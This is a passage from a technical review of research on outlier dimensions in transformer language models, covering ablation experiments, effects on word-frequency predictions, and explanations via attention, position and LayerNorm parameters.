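| Llama3-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | -7.4 | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | -4.7 | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | -0.4 | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | -0.2 | 7,911 → 9,026 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The outliers make up less than 1% of the dimensions in every model, so the accuracy drops in the upper rows are disproportionately large.

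However, none of these models collapses. StableLM-12b, the worst affected, still gets 30% of tokens right. The median probability it gives the correct token falls from about 22% to about 4%, a serious loss but much less severe than RoBERTa's near-total failure. Much of the difference is probably because the ablation came after the last layer, so no later layers could make the errors worse.

The size of the outlier values doesn't predict how much a model loses when they are zeroed. OPT-13b has the most extreme outliers, on average 29 standard deviations above the mean compared with about 9 for StableLM-12b, but it loses the least. The number of outliers is a better guide, since the two models with the fewest hardly change, but Mistral-7b loses less than Llama3-8b even though more than twice as many of its dimensions were zeroed. The researchers always removed the whole set, so these figures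 don't show whether one or two dimensions account for most of a model's loss.

Pythia's training history supports the same conclusion. EleutherAI published versions of the model saved at intervals during training, and Macocco and colleagues repeated the ablation on them. At step 4,000 (of 143,000), the model already had 38 outlier dimensions, but zeroing them reduced performance by only 0.4 points. At step 64,000 it had just 21, and zeroing them reduced performance by 5.4 points. The extreme values appeared early, and the model came to depend on them later, or perhaps on different ones, since only 11 of the 38 early outliers are still outliers in the finished model.

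### The drop in frequent words

In seven of the eight models, zeroing the outliers makes the predictions more varied. To find out which tokens the models then predict more or less often, Macocco and colleagues plotted how often a model predicted each token against the token's frequency in WikiText, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if a model predicted every token in proportion to its frequency.

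Intact Pythia-12b has a slope of 1.35, so it predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. This is unsurprising because the test counts only the model's top choice, and a common word is often the safest guess. Zeroing the outliers lowers the slope to 0.74, so the model then predicts common tokens too rarely. The slope also falls from 1.24 to 0.64 in OLMo2-13b, from 1.26 to 0.86 in Llama3-8b, from 1.22 to 0.95 in Qwen-14b and from 1.23 to 1.06 in Mistral-7b. It barely changes in Gemma-9b and OPT-13b.

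Any damaged model might scatter its guesses over more tokens. The random-dimension control doesn't rule this out, because removing the same number of random dimensions causes no damage. A better comparison would remove enough ordinary dimensions to lower accuracy by the same amount, then check whether common words are affected equally. Macocco and colleagues didn't do that, but two of their other tests address the question more directly.

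One experiment reversed the ablation, keeping the outliers and zeroing every other dimension in the last layer. Accuracy was 7.4% in OLMo2-13b, 4.7% in Pythia-12b, and between 1.2% and 1.7% in Qwen-14b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b. Keeping the same number of random dimensions gave less than 0.1%. With only its 36 outliers, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. With only its own outliers, OLMo predicted "the" 21,532 times.

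The comparison with random dimensions makes these accuracies look better than they are. "The" or "a" is the right answer for 7.5% of the passages, so a program that ignored the text and always guessed a common word would do about as well. The outliers evidently favor common words, but the test provides little evidence that they contribute anything specific to the context.

The results for the other three models are quite different. With only its four outliers kept, OPT-13b predicted "I" for 46,181 passages and was almost never right. Gemma-9b did hardly better with only its six. StableLM-12b did worse with only its outliers than with random dimensions, and typically gave the correct token a far lower probability than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would.

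### Splitting the logits

The other test needs no ablation at all. The logit for a token $t$ is the sum, over all dimensions, of the last-layer value $c_i$ times that token's entry $u_{ti}$ in the unembedding matrix. It can therefore be divided exactly into a part from the outlier dimensions $O$ and a part from the rest:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i u_{ti}$$

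For each token, zeroing the outliers removes the first sum and leaves the second unchanged.

When Pythia-12b predicts a common word such as "the", correctly or not, its 36 outlier dimensions contribute roughly as much to that word's logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. Macocco and colleagues wanted to know whether, when a common word would be wrong, the outliers lower its logit or still raise it but are outweighed by the other dimensions.

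They examined passages where Pythia predicts "States", a token that it predicts equally often with and without the outliers. In these passages, the outliers add about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States". A difference of 5 between two logits would multiply the odds of one token over the other by about 150. Pythia still predicts "States" because the remaining dimensions favor it by more than that. The same pattern holds for other tokens in Pythia and in the four other models where zeroing the outliers reduced the slope substantially. In OLMo2-13b, the outliers lower the logits of all the tokens examined, but they lower those of common words less. This still makes common words relatively more likely, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

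The outliers in these five models work roughly like a constant bonus for common words. The biases of the final LayerNorm don't depend on the text, which helps explain why the outliers' values stay so steady. In Pythia, 39 of these biases are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and 20 of those are in outlier dimensions.

The split also explains why ablation hardly affects OPT-13b and Gemma-9b. The individual outlier values are enormous, but after multiplication by the unembedding matrix, their contributions to the tokens examined add up to almost zero.

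StableLM-12b loses the most accuracy, but ablation makes its predictions less varied. Its slope rises from 1.27 to 1.72, so it predicts common words even more than before. Macocco and colleagues count it among the three models, out of eight, that don't fit their account. The title of the study's final version, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, is a fair description of the other five.

### One dimension at a time in newer models

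None of the experiments on these larger models removed a single dimension. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, did so in two recent models, Google's Gemma-2-2b-it and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b. They set one dimension of the hidden state to zero at every layer, leaving only the input embedding unchanged, and repeated this for each dimension. Of the experiments on GPT-type models, this is the closest match to the BERT test, because no value in the zeroed dimension can carry over from one layer to the next.

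They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. For each subject, they ranked the dimensions by how much accuracy fell without them, and then averaged the scores at each rank over all the subjects:

| Dimension zeroed | Gemma-2-2b-it (%) | Qwen-3-8b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 73.3 |
| The most damaging | 42.0 | 22.0 |
| 2nd | 46.8 | 38.7 |
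| 5th | 50.7 | 63.4 |
| 10th | 52.4 | 69.0 |
| 100th | 54.3 | 72.0 |

With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Zeroing one dimension out of several thousand therefore leaves Qwen-3-8b with no useful ability on this test. Its score is slightly below chance, possibly because the damaged model doesn't always answer with a valid letter.

The figures for the worst dimension are somewhat inflated. Roh and colleagues used only 50 questions per subject, so each answer is worth two points. They also picked the worst of thousands of dimensions using the same questions on which they report the score, so some dimension would look bad by luck alone. The 100th-ranked dimension has an effect of about one question per subject in either model, which gives a rough idea of how much luck contributes. Luck could account for a few points of Gemma's 14.6-point drop, but it can't explain Qwen's 51-point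 drop.

This result weakens the suggestion that GPT-2 large was robust because of its size. Qwen-3-8b has about ten times as many parameters, yet it fails after losing one dimension. The two models also differ in many other ways, but a more thorough ablation would explain the difference in results.

Older experiments on Meta's LLaMA-2 also found extreme sensitivity to a few dimensions. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) estimated each parameter's importance while training the model further on text in six languages. They then zeroed the rows and columns of each matrix that contained the most important parameters. Some of their "dimensions" are channels inside attention heads rather than coordinates of the hidden state, so the table below includes only the edits that affect how the sublayers read from and write to hidden-state coordinates.

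Each cell gives the perplexity after zeroing the top-ranked dimensions, followed by the perplexity when the researchers left two dimensions per model unchanged because they considered them outliers. With no dimensions zeroed, perplexity was about 6.4 for the 7B model and 5.9 for the 13B model.

| Sublayers edited | Dimensions zeroed | LLaMA-2-7B: all / outliers spared | LLaMA-2-13B: all / outliers spared |
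|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 168 / 9.6 | 17.6 / 13.7 |
| Attention | 3 | 68,554 / 136 | 313 / 64 |
| Attention | 10 | 68,170 / 431,318 | 5,841 / 2,675 |
| Feed-forward | 1 | 20.0 / 6.7 | 155 / 6.1 |
| Feed-forward | 3 | 74,905 / 7.7 | 33,996 / 6.7 |
| Feed-forward | 10 | 239,015 / 16.9 | 524,868 / 45.4 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, nearly all the damage depends on the two outliers. With those spared, zeroing three other highly ranked dimensions raises the 13B model's perplexity only from 5.9 to 6.7. In the attention experiments, zeroing ten highly ranked dimensions ruins either model even if the outliers are spared, while zeroing up to ten random dimensions leaves perplexity practically unchanged. Zhang and colleagues seem to have ranked the rows and columns separately for each matrix, so "one dimension" in this table may not mean the same index throughout the model.

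A separate test on LLaMA-2-13B did keep the index fixed, but it replaced the weights that write to a dimension with random numbers instead of zeros. Dimensions 2100 and 4743 caused far more damage than any others, while two dimensions picked at random, 2800 and 4200, made almost no difference.

In their most striking result, resetting one parameter out of 13 billion raised perplexity on Chinese text from 5.9 to 83,224. The parameter was the gain for dimension 2100 in a normalization step of the first layer, and it was reset to 1, its value before training. Multiplying the same gain by ten raised perplexity to 4,363. The reset did more harm than the tenfold increase, which suggests that the trained gain is well below 0.1 and that both edits made the coordinate much larger in the copy passed to attention. The experiment shows that the model can't tolerate too large a value in dimension 2100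 at that point. It isn't an ablation, so it doesn't test whether the model can work without the dimension.

### Outlier dimensions or massive activations?

The dimensions that Zhang and colleagues call outliers are mostly known for their massive activations. Sun and colleagues found LLaMA2-13B's massive activations in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Dimension 2533, one of the two spared in the 7B model, also has them. Editing a whole dimension affects these few extreme values along with all the ordinary ones.

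Zeroing only the few massive activations may be enough to cause the collapse. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did this at a single layer of LLaMA-2-7B, and perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.13 to 8,977. Replacing the activations with their average values instead left perplexity at 5.13. In Gemma-2-2B, the base version of one of the models Roh and colleagues tested, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 8 to 102.

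The LLaMA-2 results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-type models depend, as BERT does, on outlier dimensions with large values at nearly every token. The same doubt applies to Roh and colleagues' sweep, which zeroed dimensions at every token, including the first, and ranked them by the resulting damage. A cleaner test would zero the dimension everywhere except at the tokens with massive activations, but neither group did this.

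Such a test would be easier in some models than in others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a model's hidden states lies along a single direction (a fixed combination of coordinates, not one coordinate). In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the share is 97%, but it drops to 3% when they leave out the first token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token, so sparing only that token wouldn't separate the two kinds of extreme value.

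## What do the errors after ablation suggest the dimensions were doing?

Researchers have tried to infer what outlier dimensions do from the mistakes a model makes without them and from what their values correlate with in the intact model. For BERT-type models, they have proposed that the dimensions reflect how common a token is, direct attention to special tokens, or carry information about position.

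### Which words the damaged BERT predicts

Puccetti and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences and counted how often BERT-base predicted each token, with and without dimensions 308 and 381. Without the two dimensions, the model predicted common words more often and rare words less often. The paper shows this in a scatter plot but gives no summary statistic, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. In RoBERTa, the clearest change after ablation is that the model predicts the end-of-text marker far more often. Puccetti and colleagues count this as the same behavior, but one overused token is weak evidence of a general preference for frequent words.

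The damaged BERT also predicts the wrong kinds of word. Where the text had an adjective, BERT with both dimensions removed predicted an adjective only 35% of the time, a noun 16% and a punctuation mark 10%. Removing 381 alone makes BERT predict more nouns and punctuation. Removing 308 alone barely changes the mix of word types, which is surprising because it raises the loss much more. Perhaps BERT without 308 still predicts the right kind of word but often the wrong word.

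### Frequency of the input tokens

Puccetti and colleagues also tested whether the values in these dimensions are related to token frequency in the intact model. They ran the WikiText validation set through BERT-base and recorded every token's values at dimensions 308 and 381 in each layer. They correlated the size of those values with how often the token occurs in a corpus similar to BERT's training data. The correlation reaches about 0.5, much higher than for random dimensions. At that peak, frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the size of the values. In a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the correlation peaks at only 0.3.

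Zeroing each dimension in one layer at a time shows where it matters. Removing dimension 381 hurts both masked-word prediction and MNLI most in layers 4 to 6, where its values also correlate most with frequency. Dimension 308's values correlate strongly with frequency in the early layers and weakly in the final ones, but removing it hurts masked-word prediction most near the end, around layers 10 and 11. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 resembles 381 and dimension 77 resembles 308, though layer 4 is an exception for both.

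If these dimensions mattered because they carry frequency information, we would expect the result for 381 but not the result for 308, the dimension BERT needs most for predicting masked words. Puccetti and colleagues treat 308 as a second type of outlier rather than a counterexample, but a frequency hypothesis that allows both a direct and an inverse relationship is hard to disprove. They acknowledge that the correlations can't establish a cause, and they also trained BERT-medium models on altered text to test for one.

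### Attention to special tokens

Every BERT input begins with a marker token and ends with a separator token. An attention map shows how much the token in each row attends to the token in each column. If nearly all tokens attend to the separator, its column appears as a vertical bar.

Puccetti and colleagues compared the attention maps of all 12 heads in BERT-base's tenth layer before and after zeroing both outlier dimensions, using one MNLI sentence pair. Zeroing them removes the prominent vertical bars in the intact model's maps. Diagonal patterns then look stronger, but only because the softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, so the other weights grow when the weight on the separator token shrinks.

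They then ran a broader test on 1,500 WikiText sequences. In each head, they correlated the average attention a token received from the whole sequence with the size of its values at dimensions 308 and 381. The correlation was about zero for random dimensions and clearly higher on average for the two outliers, although it was negative in some of the first and last layers. For 308, it was high in the early layers and declined toward the end, while for 381 it rose around layers 4 and 5 and disappeared in the last layer. Leaving out the special tokens preserved the broad pattern but made it less consistent across heads.

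This test shows that tokens with large outlier values tend to receive more attention in the intact model, but the evidence that the bars vanish after ablation is still a single example. Measuring attention on the same 1,500 sequences with the dimensions zeroed would have tested whether the bars usually vanish.

It isn't obvious why losing attention to a separator should hurt. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that attention heads with a specific function attend to the separator when that function isn't needed, and that attending more or less to it barely changes BERT's output. They therefore interpret this attention as a way for a head to do nothing.

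Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, examined a head in BERT-base's eleventh layer and found that a few dimensions determine whether tokens attend to the separator. They suggest that the outliers merely help produce this attention pattern. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) develops the idea into the hypothesis that, to leave a token's hidden state unchanged, a head needs to put most of its attention on tokens that contribute almost nothing, such as separators.

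If this is right, the ablation could do a lot of damage even though the separator itself contributes little. Attention weights must sum to one, so heads that should do nothing would start adding content from ordinary words. The correlation with frequency could then be partly a by-product, since separators and punctuation are both very common and heavily attended. Puccetti and colleagues also hypothesize that the model fails because it can no longer focus on special tokens, but they didn't test whether restoring the normal attention weights in the ablated model would restore its performance.

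### Position

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, trace the outliers to position embeddings instead. Self-attention does not encode word order by itself, so BERT and RoBERTa add a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence, to each token's embedding at the input. From the fourth position onward, dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8% of RoBERTa's position embeddings. It also has the largest value in every hidden state they examined after the input.

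They found an extreme value at dimension 557 in BERT-base, but only in the embedding of the first position. They propose that LayerNorm then spreads this value to other positions, because it applies the same gains and biases to every token. Kovaleva and colleagues didn't zero dimension 557, presumably because the two groups used different versions of BERT-base.

To test for positional information, Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a token's position in the sentence from its hidden state. They trained one probe per layer, on film reviews of fewer than 300 tokens. They then defined dimension $i$'s contribution to the prediction as

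$$c(i) = |w_i v_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the probe's weight for that dimension and $v_i$ is the value of the dimension. The outlier dimensions contributed more than any others.

This measure favors outliers, because a very large $v_i$ gives a large product even if the weight is ordinary. A value of 20 with a weight of 0.1 counts twice as much as a value of 1 with a weight of 1, even if the 20 is the same at every position and so carries no positional information. The probe also had no bias term. A dimension with a large, nearly constant value can serve as one, so the probe might use it whether or not it carries positional information. Measuring how much the probe's accuracy falls when the dimension is removed would have been more informative.

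The probe's accuracy also fits poorly with a positional explanation of the damage in BERT. The probe recovers position almost perfectly from the lowest three layers and less accurately from higher ones, but zeroing dimensions 381 and 308 does the most harm in layers 4 to 6 and near the end of the network. The explanation fits RoBERTa better, because RoBERTa retains more positional information in its upper layers and zeroing dimension 588 does the most harm close to the input.

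Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outlier coordinates in all of BERT's input embeddings, including the position embeddings, and in the normalization that follows. The large values still appeared in later layers. A trained BERT therefore doesn't need the position embeddings to produce them, although position could still have started the pattern during training.

Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa-base models from scratch on English Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, one with position embeddings and one without. In the model with position embeddings, dimension 81 had the largest value in 83% of hidden states, while the model without them had no outlier dimensions.

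However, the second model was also very bad at predicting words. Its validation perplexity was 354.0, against 4.3 for the other, because without position embeddings it cannot use the order of the tokens. It may have lacked outliers because it had no position embeddings, or because it never learned much. The second explanation is plausible because Kovaleva and colleagues saw outliers begin to emerge in their own BERT at about the time its loss began to fall. A standard RoBERTa stopped early in training, at a perplexity of about 354, would have made a fairer comparison.

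The perplexity of 354 for the model trained without positions also gives a rough idea of how poorly a model predicts text without any word order. Zeroing dimensions 588 and 77 raises RoBERTa's perplexity on WikiText much higher, to about 2,600. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the test texts differ and the model trained without positions could adapt to their absence. Still, the gap suggests that the ablation disrupts more than position information.

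The three accounts are hard to separate partly because they involve the same few tokens. BERT's special tokens are among the most frequent in its training data, they receive a large share of the attention, and one of them always comes first. Puccetti and colleagues found the same overall trend when they repeated their frequency analysis without special tokens, so these tokens can't explain the whole trend. The researchers suggest that both frequency and position may play a role.

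### The opposite result in GPT-type models

Zeroing outlier dimensions makes BERT predict common words more often, but it makes most of the GPT-type models studied by Macocco and colleagues predict them less often. They note the conflict themselves and suggest that it may come from the type of model or from the way each study defined outliers. The experiments differ in other ways too:

| | Puccetti and colleagues | Macocco and colleagues |
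|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT-base and RoBERTa-base | Eight GPT-type models |
| Where they zeroed the dimensions | Every layer | The last layer only |
| How they chose the dimensions | LayerNorm parameters and damage on MNLI | Large values in the last layer |
| Which frequency they compared with the values | That of the token the model reads | That of the token the model predicts |

The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because StableLM-12b is also a GPT-type model, but after ablation it predicts common words even more often, as BERT does.

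Some of the findings don't conflict, because input frequency and output frequency are different. A dimension can have a large value whenever the model reads "the" without making it more likely to predict "the". When BERT fills in a blank, the token it reads at that position is usually the mask marker, whatever the missing word is, so the correlation with input frequency is little evidence of which words the model will put there. But both studies also counted which words the models predicted, so this distinction doesn't resolve their conflict over predictions.

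The location of the ablation offers a more convincing explanation for the errors. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied the components that turn BERT's final hidden states into word probabilities. These include one more LayerNorm, whose biases favor common words. Removing those biases from BERT-base roughly doubled the gap between its average predictions and the actual word frequencies, from 0.20 to 0.39 as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Before BERT adds the biases, its vectors contain almost none of this preference for common words.

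Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in BERT's layers doesn't change these later biases. If the damaged hidden states carry less information about the context, the constant push toward common words has more influence on the prediction. In the GPT-type models, Macocco and colleagues zeroed coordinates after the final LayerNorm, just before the unembedding matrix, which removed much of that push. This would explain both results without giving the dimensions opposite functions. It also fits Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that zeroing BERT's outliers in the last layer alone does little harm, which suggests that most of the damage comes from later layers processing the altered hidden states.

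A drift toward common words may also be a general symptom of uncertainty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that when a 410-million-parameter Pythia model is less certain about the next token, its output is closer to plain token frequencies. If BERT behaves similarly, almost any damage that obscured the context would make it favor common words. The random-dimension control can't rule this out because, as in the GPT-type experiments, ablating random dimensions does no damage.

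### From errors to function

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with brain lesions, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes ablation as the neural-network counterpart of lesion studies. If damage to a brain region impairs some behavior, researchers assume that the region helps to produce it. This is reasonable, but the region could be helping in many different ways.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the chip used in early Atari consoles, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the others sometimes stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing else about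 the chip might conclude that it contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and one game happens to depend on a circuit that the others do not need. The experiment correctly identifies which transistors each game needs, but it is a mistake to describe a transistor by the behavior that fails without it. Calling dimension 381 a "frequency dimension" because BERT mispredicts rare words without it could be the same mistake.

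The inference is also unreliable because different kinds of damage can cause the same symptom. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* makes this point about Broca's aphasia, a difficulty in producing speech. When a function depends on several regions, a symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged, though some researchers assumed that Broca's aphasia always resulted from damage to Broca's area. In BERT, lost frequency information, misdirected attention and scrambled positions could all make the context harder to use and so produce the same bias toward common words.

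Even a clean ablation can produce errors that suggest the wrong function. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia that brings the model's output closer to the true token frequencies and makes it less confident. The model otherwise predicts common tokens too often, and the neuron corrects this by suppressing them and promoting rare ones. Removing the neuron shifts predictions toward common tokens, which could easily be misread as evidence that its function is to produce rare words.

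They also measured how such neurons affect the loss. They ablated each neuron, then restored the part of the logits that reflects token frequency. If most of the change in loss disappeared, the neuron had been acting mainly through frequency. A similar test on BERT would zero dimension 308 and restore only that part of the logits. If most of the damage remained, the shift toward common words would be a symptom rather than the main cause of the higher loss.

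## Why do some ablations of outlier dimensions change almost nothing?

In several experiments, researchers zeroed dimensions with very large values and saw almost no effect. In most of these experiments, they zeroed the dimensions in only one layer or after the last layer. In others, whatever used the vectors afterwards had never learned to depend on the zeroed dimension.

### Large in cosine similarity, small in the predictions

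Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied versions of GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They started from cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much each dimension contributes. They averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Three dimensions account for 97% of the average similarity in GPT-2's final layer, and a single dimension accounts for 97% in XLNet's. Timkey and van Schijndel call these "rogue dimensions". They identify them by hidden-state values, so their list may not match one based on LayerNorm parameters.

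They then zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, for each of the last four layers, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the ablation. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It measures change, not harm, so an ablation that improved the predictions would also score above zero. If the intact model's probabilities were exactly right, the KL divergence would equal the increase in cross-entropy loss.

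The rogue dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no influence on average across 10,000 predictions. The mismatch between the dimensions' size and their influence was smaller in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel report each dimension's influence only as a share of the total over all 768 dimensions. An average dimension would have a share of 0.13%, which is too small to see in their chart, so the chart can't distinguish a dimension with almost no influence from an average one. They call the changes in GPT-2 and XLNet "vanishingly small" but give no absolute figures. They also note that zeroing a rogue dimension often changes the output more than zeroing another dimension does.

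Averaging over tokens may hide some effects too. Many rogue dimensions take unusual values at the first token of the input or at full stops. A change at the first token after the last layer can affect only the prediction at that token, which is less than 1% of the predictions in a 128-token passage.

Cosine similarity also exaggerates large values, because it multiplies the two vectors' values in each dimension. In XLNet's final layer, dimension 667 has an average value of 180, while the other dimensions average about -0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 values add up to only about 460, so dimension 667 almost entirely determines the similarity score. A logit instead multiplies each value by a learned weight, which can be tiny, so a large value can have little effect on it.

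### Which LayerNorm they zeroed in GPT-2

Timkey and van Schijndel write that they zeroed the "appropriate" LayerNorm gains and biases. This is ambiguous for GPT-2, because its layers don't end with a LayerNorm.

The models came from Hugging Face's library, whose code makes the answer fairly clear. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the program returns 13 hidden states for each token. The first is the input embedding, and the next eleven are the unnormalized outputs of layers 1 to 11. The last is the output of layer 12 after the final LayerNorm. The program multiplies this last state by the unembedding matrix, with no bias, to get the logits.

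The paper's layer 12 therefore already includes the final LayerNorm, and the gain and bias that Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed there almost certainly belong to that LayerNorm. Their similarity figures fit this reading. In layer 11, the three largest dimensions contribute about 27% each, but in layer 12 the largest contributes 76%. Unequal gains applied between the two measurements could easily cause such a jump.

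The GPT-2 ablation changed the last values the model computes before its logits. No attention sublayer, feed-forward sublayer or normalization followed that could spread the change to other coordinates. In layers 9 to 11, zeroing LayerNorm parameters would have left the outlier value in the hidden state, so the final-layer result is easier to interpret.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

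A dimension in the last layer can be enormous and still have no effect on the predictions. It adds its value $c$ times the unembedding entry $u_t$ to the logit of token $t$. If the entry is the same for every token, the dimension adds the same amount $k$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+k}}{\sum_s e^{z_s+k}} = \frac{e^k e^{z_t}}{e^k\sum_s e^{z_s}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

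Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a dimension with a value of 180, like XLNet's dimension 667. All the other dimensions together give the tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the large dimension's entry is 0.02 for every token, it adds 3.6 to each logit, making them 5.6, 4.6 and 3.6. Zeroing that dimension returns the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities stay exactly the same.

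Now suppose the third token's entry is 0.03 instead. The dimension adds 5.4 to that token's logit and 3.6 to the others, and zeroing it changes the probabilities a great deal:

| Token | Logit from the other dimensions | Intact probability, equal entries | Intact probability, third entry 0.03 | Probability after zeroing, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 66.5% | 45.7% | 66.5% |
| Second | 1 | 24.5% | 16.8% | 24.5% |
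| Third | 0 | 9.0% | 37.4% | 9.0% |

The KL divergence is 0 with equal entries and about 0.30 with the slightly unequal ones. In general, zeroing the dimension changes the log-odds between tokens $s$ and $t$ by $-c\,(u_s - u_t)$, so even a large $c$ has no effect when the entries $u_s$ and $u_t$ are equal. But when $c$ is very large, even a small difference matters: at $c = 180$, a gap of 0.01 changes the odds between those tokens by a factor of about 6.

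The argument also holds if the dimension's value varies by position. It could be 180 at one position and -50 at the next, and zeroing it would still make no difference as long as the dimension's entries in the unembedding matrix were equal.

Ablating a dimension would also change little if its unembedding entries were close to zero. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the unembedding matrices of GPT-2 models have an "effective null space", a set of directions in which even a large change to the hidden state barely changes any logit. It is more pronounced in the smaller models. It is plausible that GPT-2's rogue dimensions lie among these directions, but the directions are combinations of many coordinates, and the finding doesn't establish that they include the rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel didn't examine the unembedding entries of their rogue dimensions,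 so equal entries and tiny entries both remain possible.

Macocco and colleagues found that last-layer ablation harmed Pythia-12b and several other newer models but had little effect on OPT-13b and Gemma-9b.

BERT has an extra LayerNorm before the unembedding matrix, where a large coordinate can still affect the others, so the softmax argument doesn't apply directly. This may be why size and influence matched more closely in BERT.

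### One layer or all twelve

The number of layers after the cut also matters, though in a less simple way than one might expect. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed BERT-base's dimensions 308 and 381 in some of the layers and measured the masked-word loss on WikiText, which was 2.30 for the intact model:

| Layers in which both dimensions were zeroed | Parameters zeroed | Loss | Increase | Perplexity |
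|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 4 | 2.33 | 0.03 | 10.3 |
| 12 only | 4 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 11 and 12 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.37 | 14.4 |
| 9 to 12 | 16 | 2.81 | 0.51 | 16.6 |
| 7 to 12 | 24 | 2.87 | 0.57 | 17.6 |
| All | 48 | 4.53 | 2.23 | 92.8 |

The layer 12 result is the closest BERT counterpart to the GPT-2 experiment. No later layers process the altered vector, and the damage is less than a twentieth of the total. If BERT's probabilities are roughly accurate, a loss increase of 0.10 suggests a KL divergence of about 0.1, which gives some idea of the scale missing from Timkey and van Schijndel's chart.

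Ablation also has less to remove in layer 12. According to the appendix of *BERT Busters*, the gain of dimension 308 is the largest in layer 11 but the smallest in layer 12, at 0.273. The bias of dimension 381 is also the largest in layer 11, but in layer 12 it is -0.021, almost exactly the average. So the last LayerNorm may already have shrunk most of what the ablation would remove.

Layer 1 is harder to explain, because the loss rises by only 0.03 even though damage could accumulate over the eleven layers that follow. The next layer probably restores part of the missing coordinate. The output LayerNorm of layer 2 adds a bias of -0.678 to dimension 308, whatever value came out of layer 1. That is the largest bias in the layer, where the average is -0.034. Zeroing the dimension in every layer removes these later biases too, so the coordinate can't recover by the end of any layer.

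In preliminary tests, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the weights at the outlier positions in BERT's input embeddings and linear layers and found no significant change in performance. The same mechanism would explain this result, because those edits did not change the output LayerNorms, whose biases could still produce large values at the same coordinates.

The loss doesn't rise in proportion to the number of layers ablated. Extending the ablation from the last four layers to the last six adds only 0.06 to the loss, while extending it to all twelve adds another 1.66. Part of this larger increase probably comes from layers 4 to 6, where Puccetti and colleagues found that removing dimension 381 does the most harm. BERT may also tolerate the ablation as long as some layers still supply the usual values. A run with the ablation limited to layers 1 to 6 would have helped separate these explanations.

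Timkey and van Schijndel barely changed XLNet's predictions by zeroing its largest dimension in the final layer, but Kovaleva and colleagues seriously damaged the model by zeroing two dimensions in every layer. The results could differ because Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed more dimensions in more layers. The choice of dimensions may also matter, since Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by their contribution to cosine similarity, while Kovaleva and colleagues picked the two whose removal did the most damage.

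### Clipping finished vectors

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo and colleagues let BERT and RoBERTa process each text normally and zeroed the outliers only in the vectors that came out. They call this clipping. They clipped dimension 557 in BERT-base and dimensions 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base. No later layer received a clipped vector, and they didn't use the models to predict words. They tested how useful the vectors were for other purposes:

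| Test | What it measures | BERT before → after | RoBERTa before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
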